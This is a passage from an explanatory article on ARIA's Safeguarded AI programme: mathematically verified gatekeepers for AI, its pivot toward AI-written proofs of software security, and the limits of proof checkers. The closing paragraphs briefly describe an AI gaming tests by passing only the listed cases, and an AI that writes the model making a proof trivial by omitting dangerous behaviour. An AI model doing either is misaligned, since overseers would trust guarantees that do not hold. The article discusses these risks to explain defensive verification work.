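The UK's Advanced Research and Invention Agency (ARIA) has committed £59 million to these ideas through its Safeguarded AI programme, which David Dalrymple launched and Nora Ammann now directs. The programme began in mid-2024 and will end in late 2027. Its original aim was to let advanced AI do valuable work in safety-critical fields under mathematical guarantees, and to build agreement that powerful AI should operate only through a verified gatekeeper, which plays much the same role as the monitor between a network and the brakes.

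The programme has since changed course. In ARIA's *AI progress and a Safeguarded AI pivot* (2025), Dalrymple says he cancelled a planned team to develop specialised AI because general-purpose models were improving so fast that he expected them to have many of the necessary abilities soon anyway. Ammann says that £18 million went to software tools for modelling and proof instead, and that early international agreement on gatekeepers has become less likely.

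ARIA's *Safeguarded AI* web page also reports that the agency dropped a planned call for projects on cyber-physical systems. The agency is funding eight cybersecurity projects with £22 million. Ammann still hopes to move into energy and transport later, but for now the emphasis is on using AI to prove that ordinary software is secure. Hatfield-Dodds broadly favours such tools but does not think they replace work on the safety of AI itself.

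In an earlier US military research programme, verified software components withstood expert attackers, even on a helicopter that carried people. But verification takes a lot of work. Ammann mentions that the language model Claude Opus 4.6 rewrote a 16,000-line program on its own, which would take a human engineer an estimated two to 17 weeks. If that program needed as many proofs per line as the software of the Paris Métro's Line 14, someone would have to supply more than 5,000 proofs.

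GPT-5 completed five hybrid-system proofs for Kabra and colleagues, which suggests that AI could do much of this work. A freeway proof today might not need a person to enter 453 steps by hand. But five problems are a small sample, and none involved a neural network. *From Patching Bugs to Proving Them Gone*, an essay from ARIA, treats it as an open question whether such methods are ready for critical software in industry.

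A proof checker also makes it harder for an AI to cheat. A program can pass a list of tests by giving the right answers to those tests and no others, but, as Dalrymple points out, it can pass a proof checker only if it is right in every case the specification covers.

But the checker doesn't check whether the specification and the model are adequate. KeYmaera accepted the safety proof for the second freeway model despite the Zeno effect, because the specification covered only the car's speed. An AI that also wrote the model could make a proof easy by leaving out everything dangerous, as in the ping-pong example. Ammann expects that, as proofs become easier to produce, trust will depend mainly on the specification and assumptions, and she wants tools that help people check them. Dickson predicts that AI will help with proofs much sooner than with models of the world.
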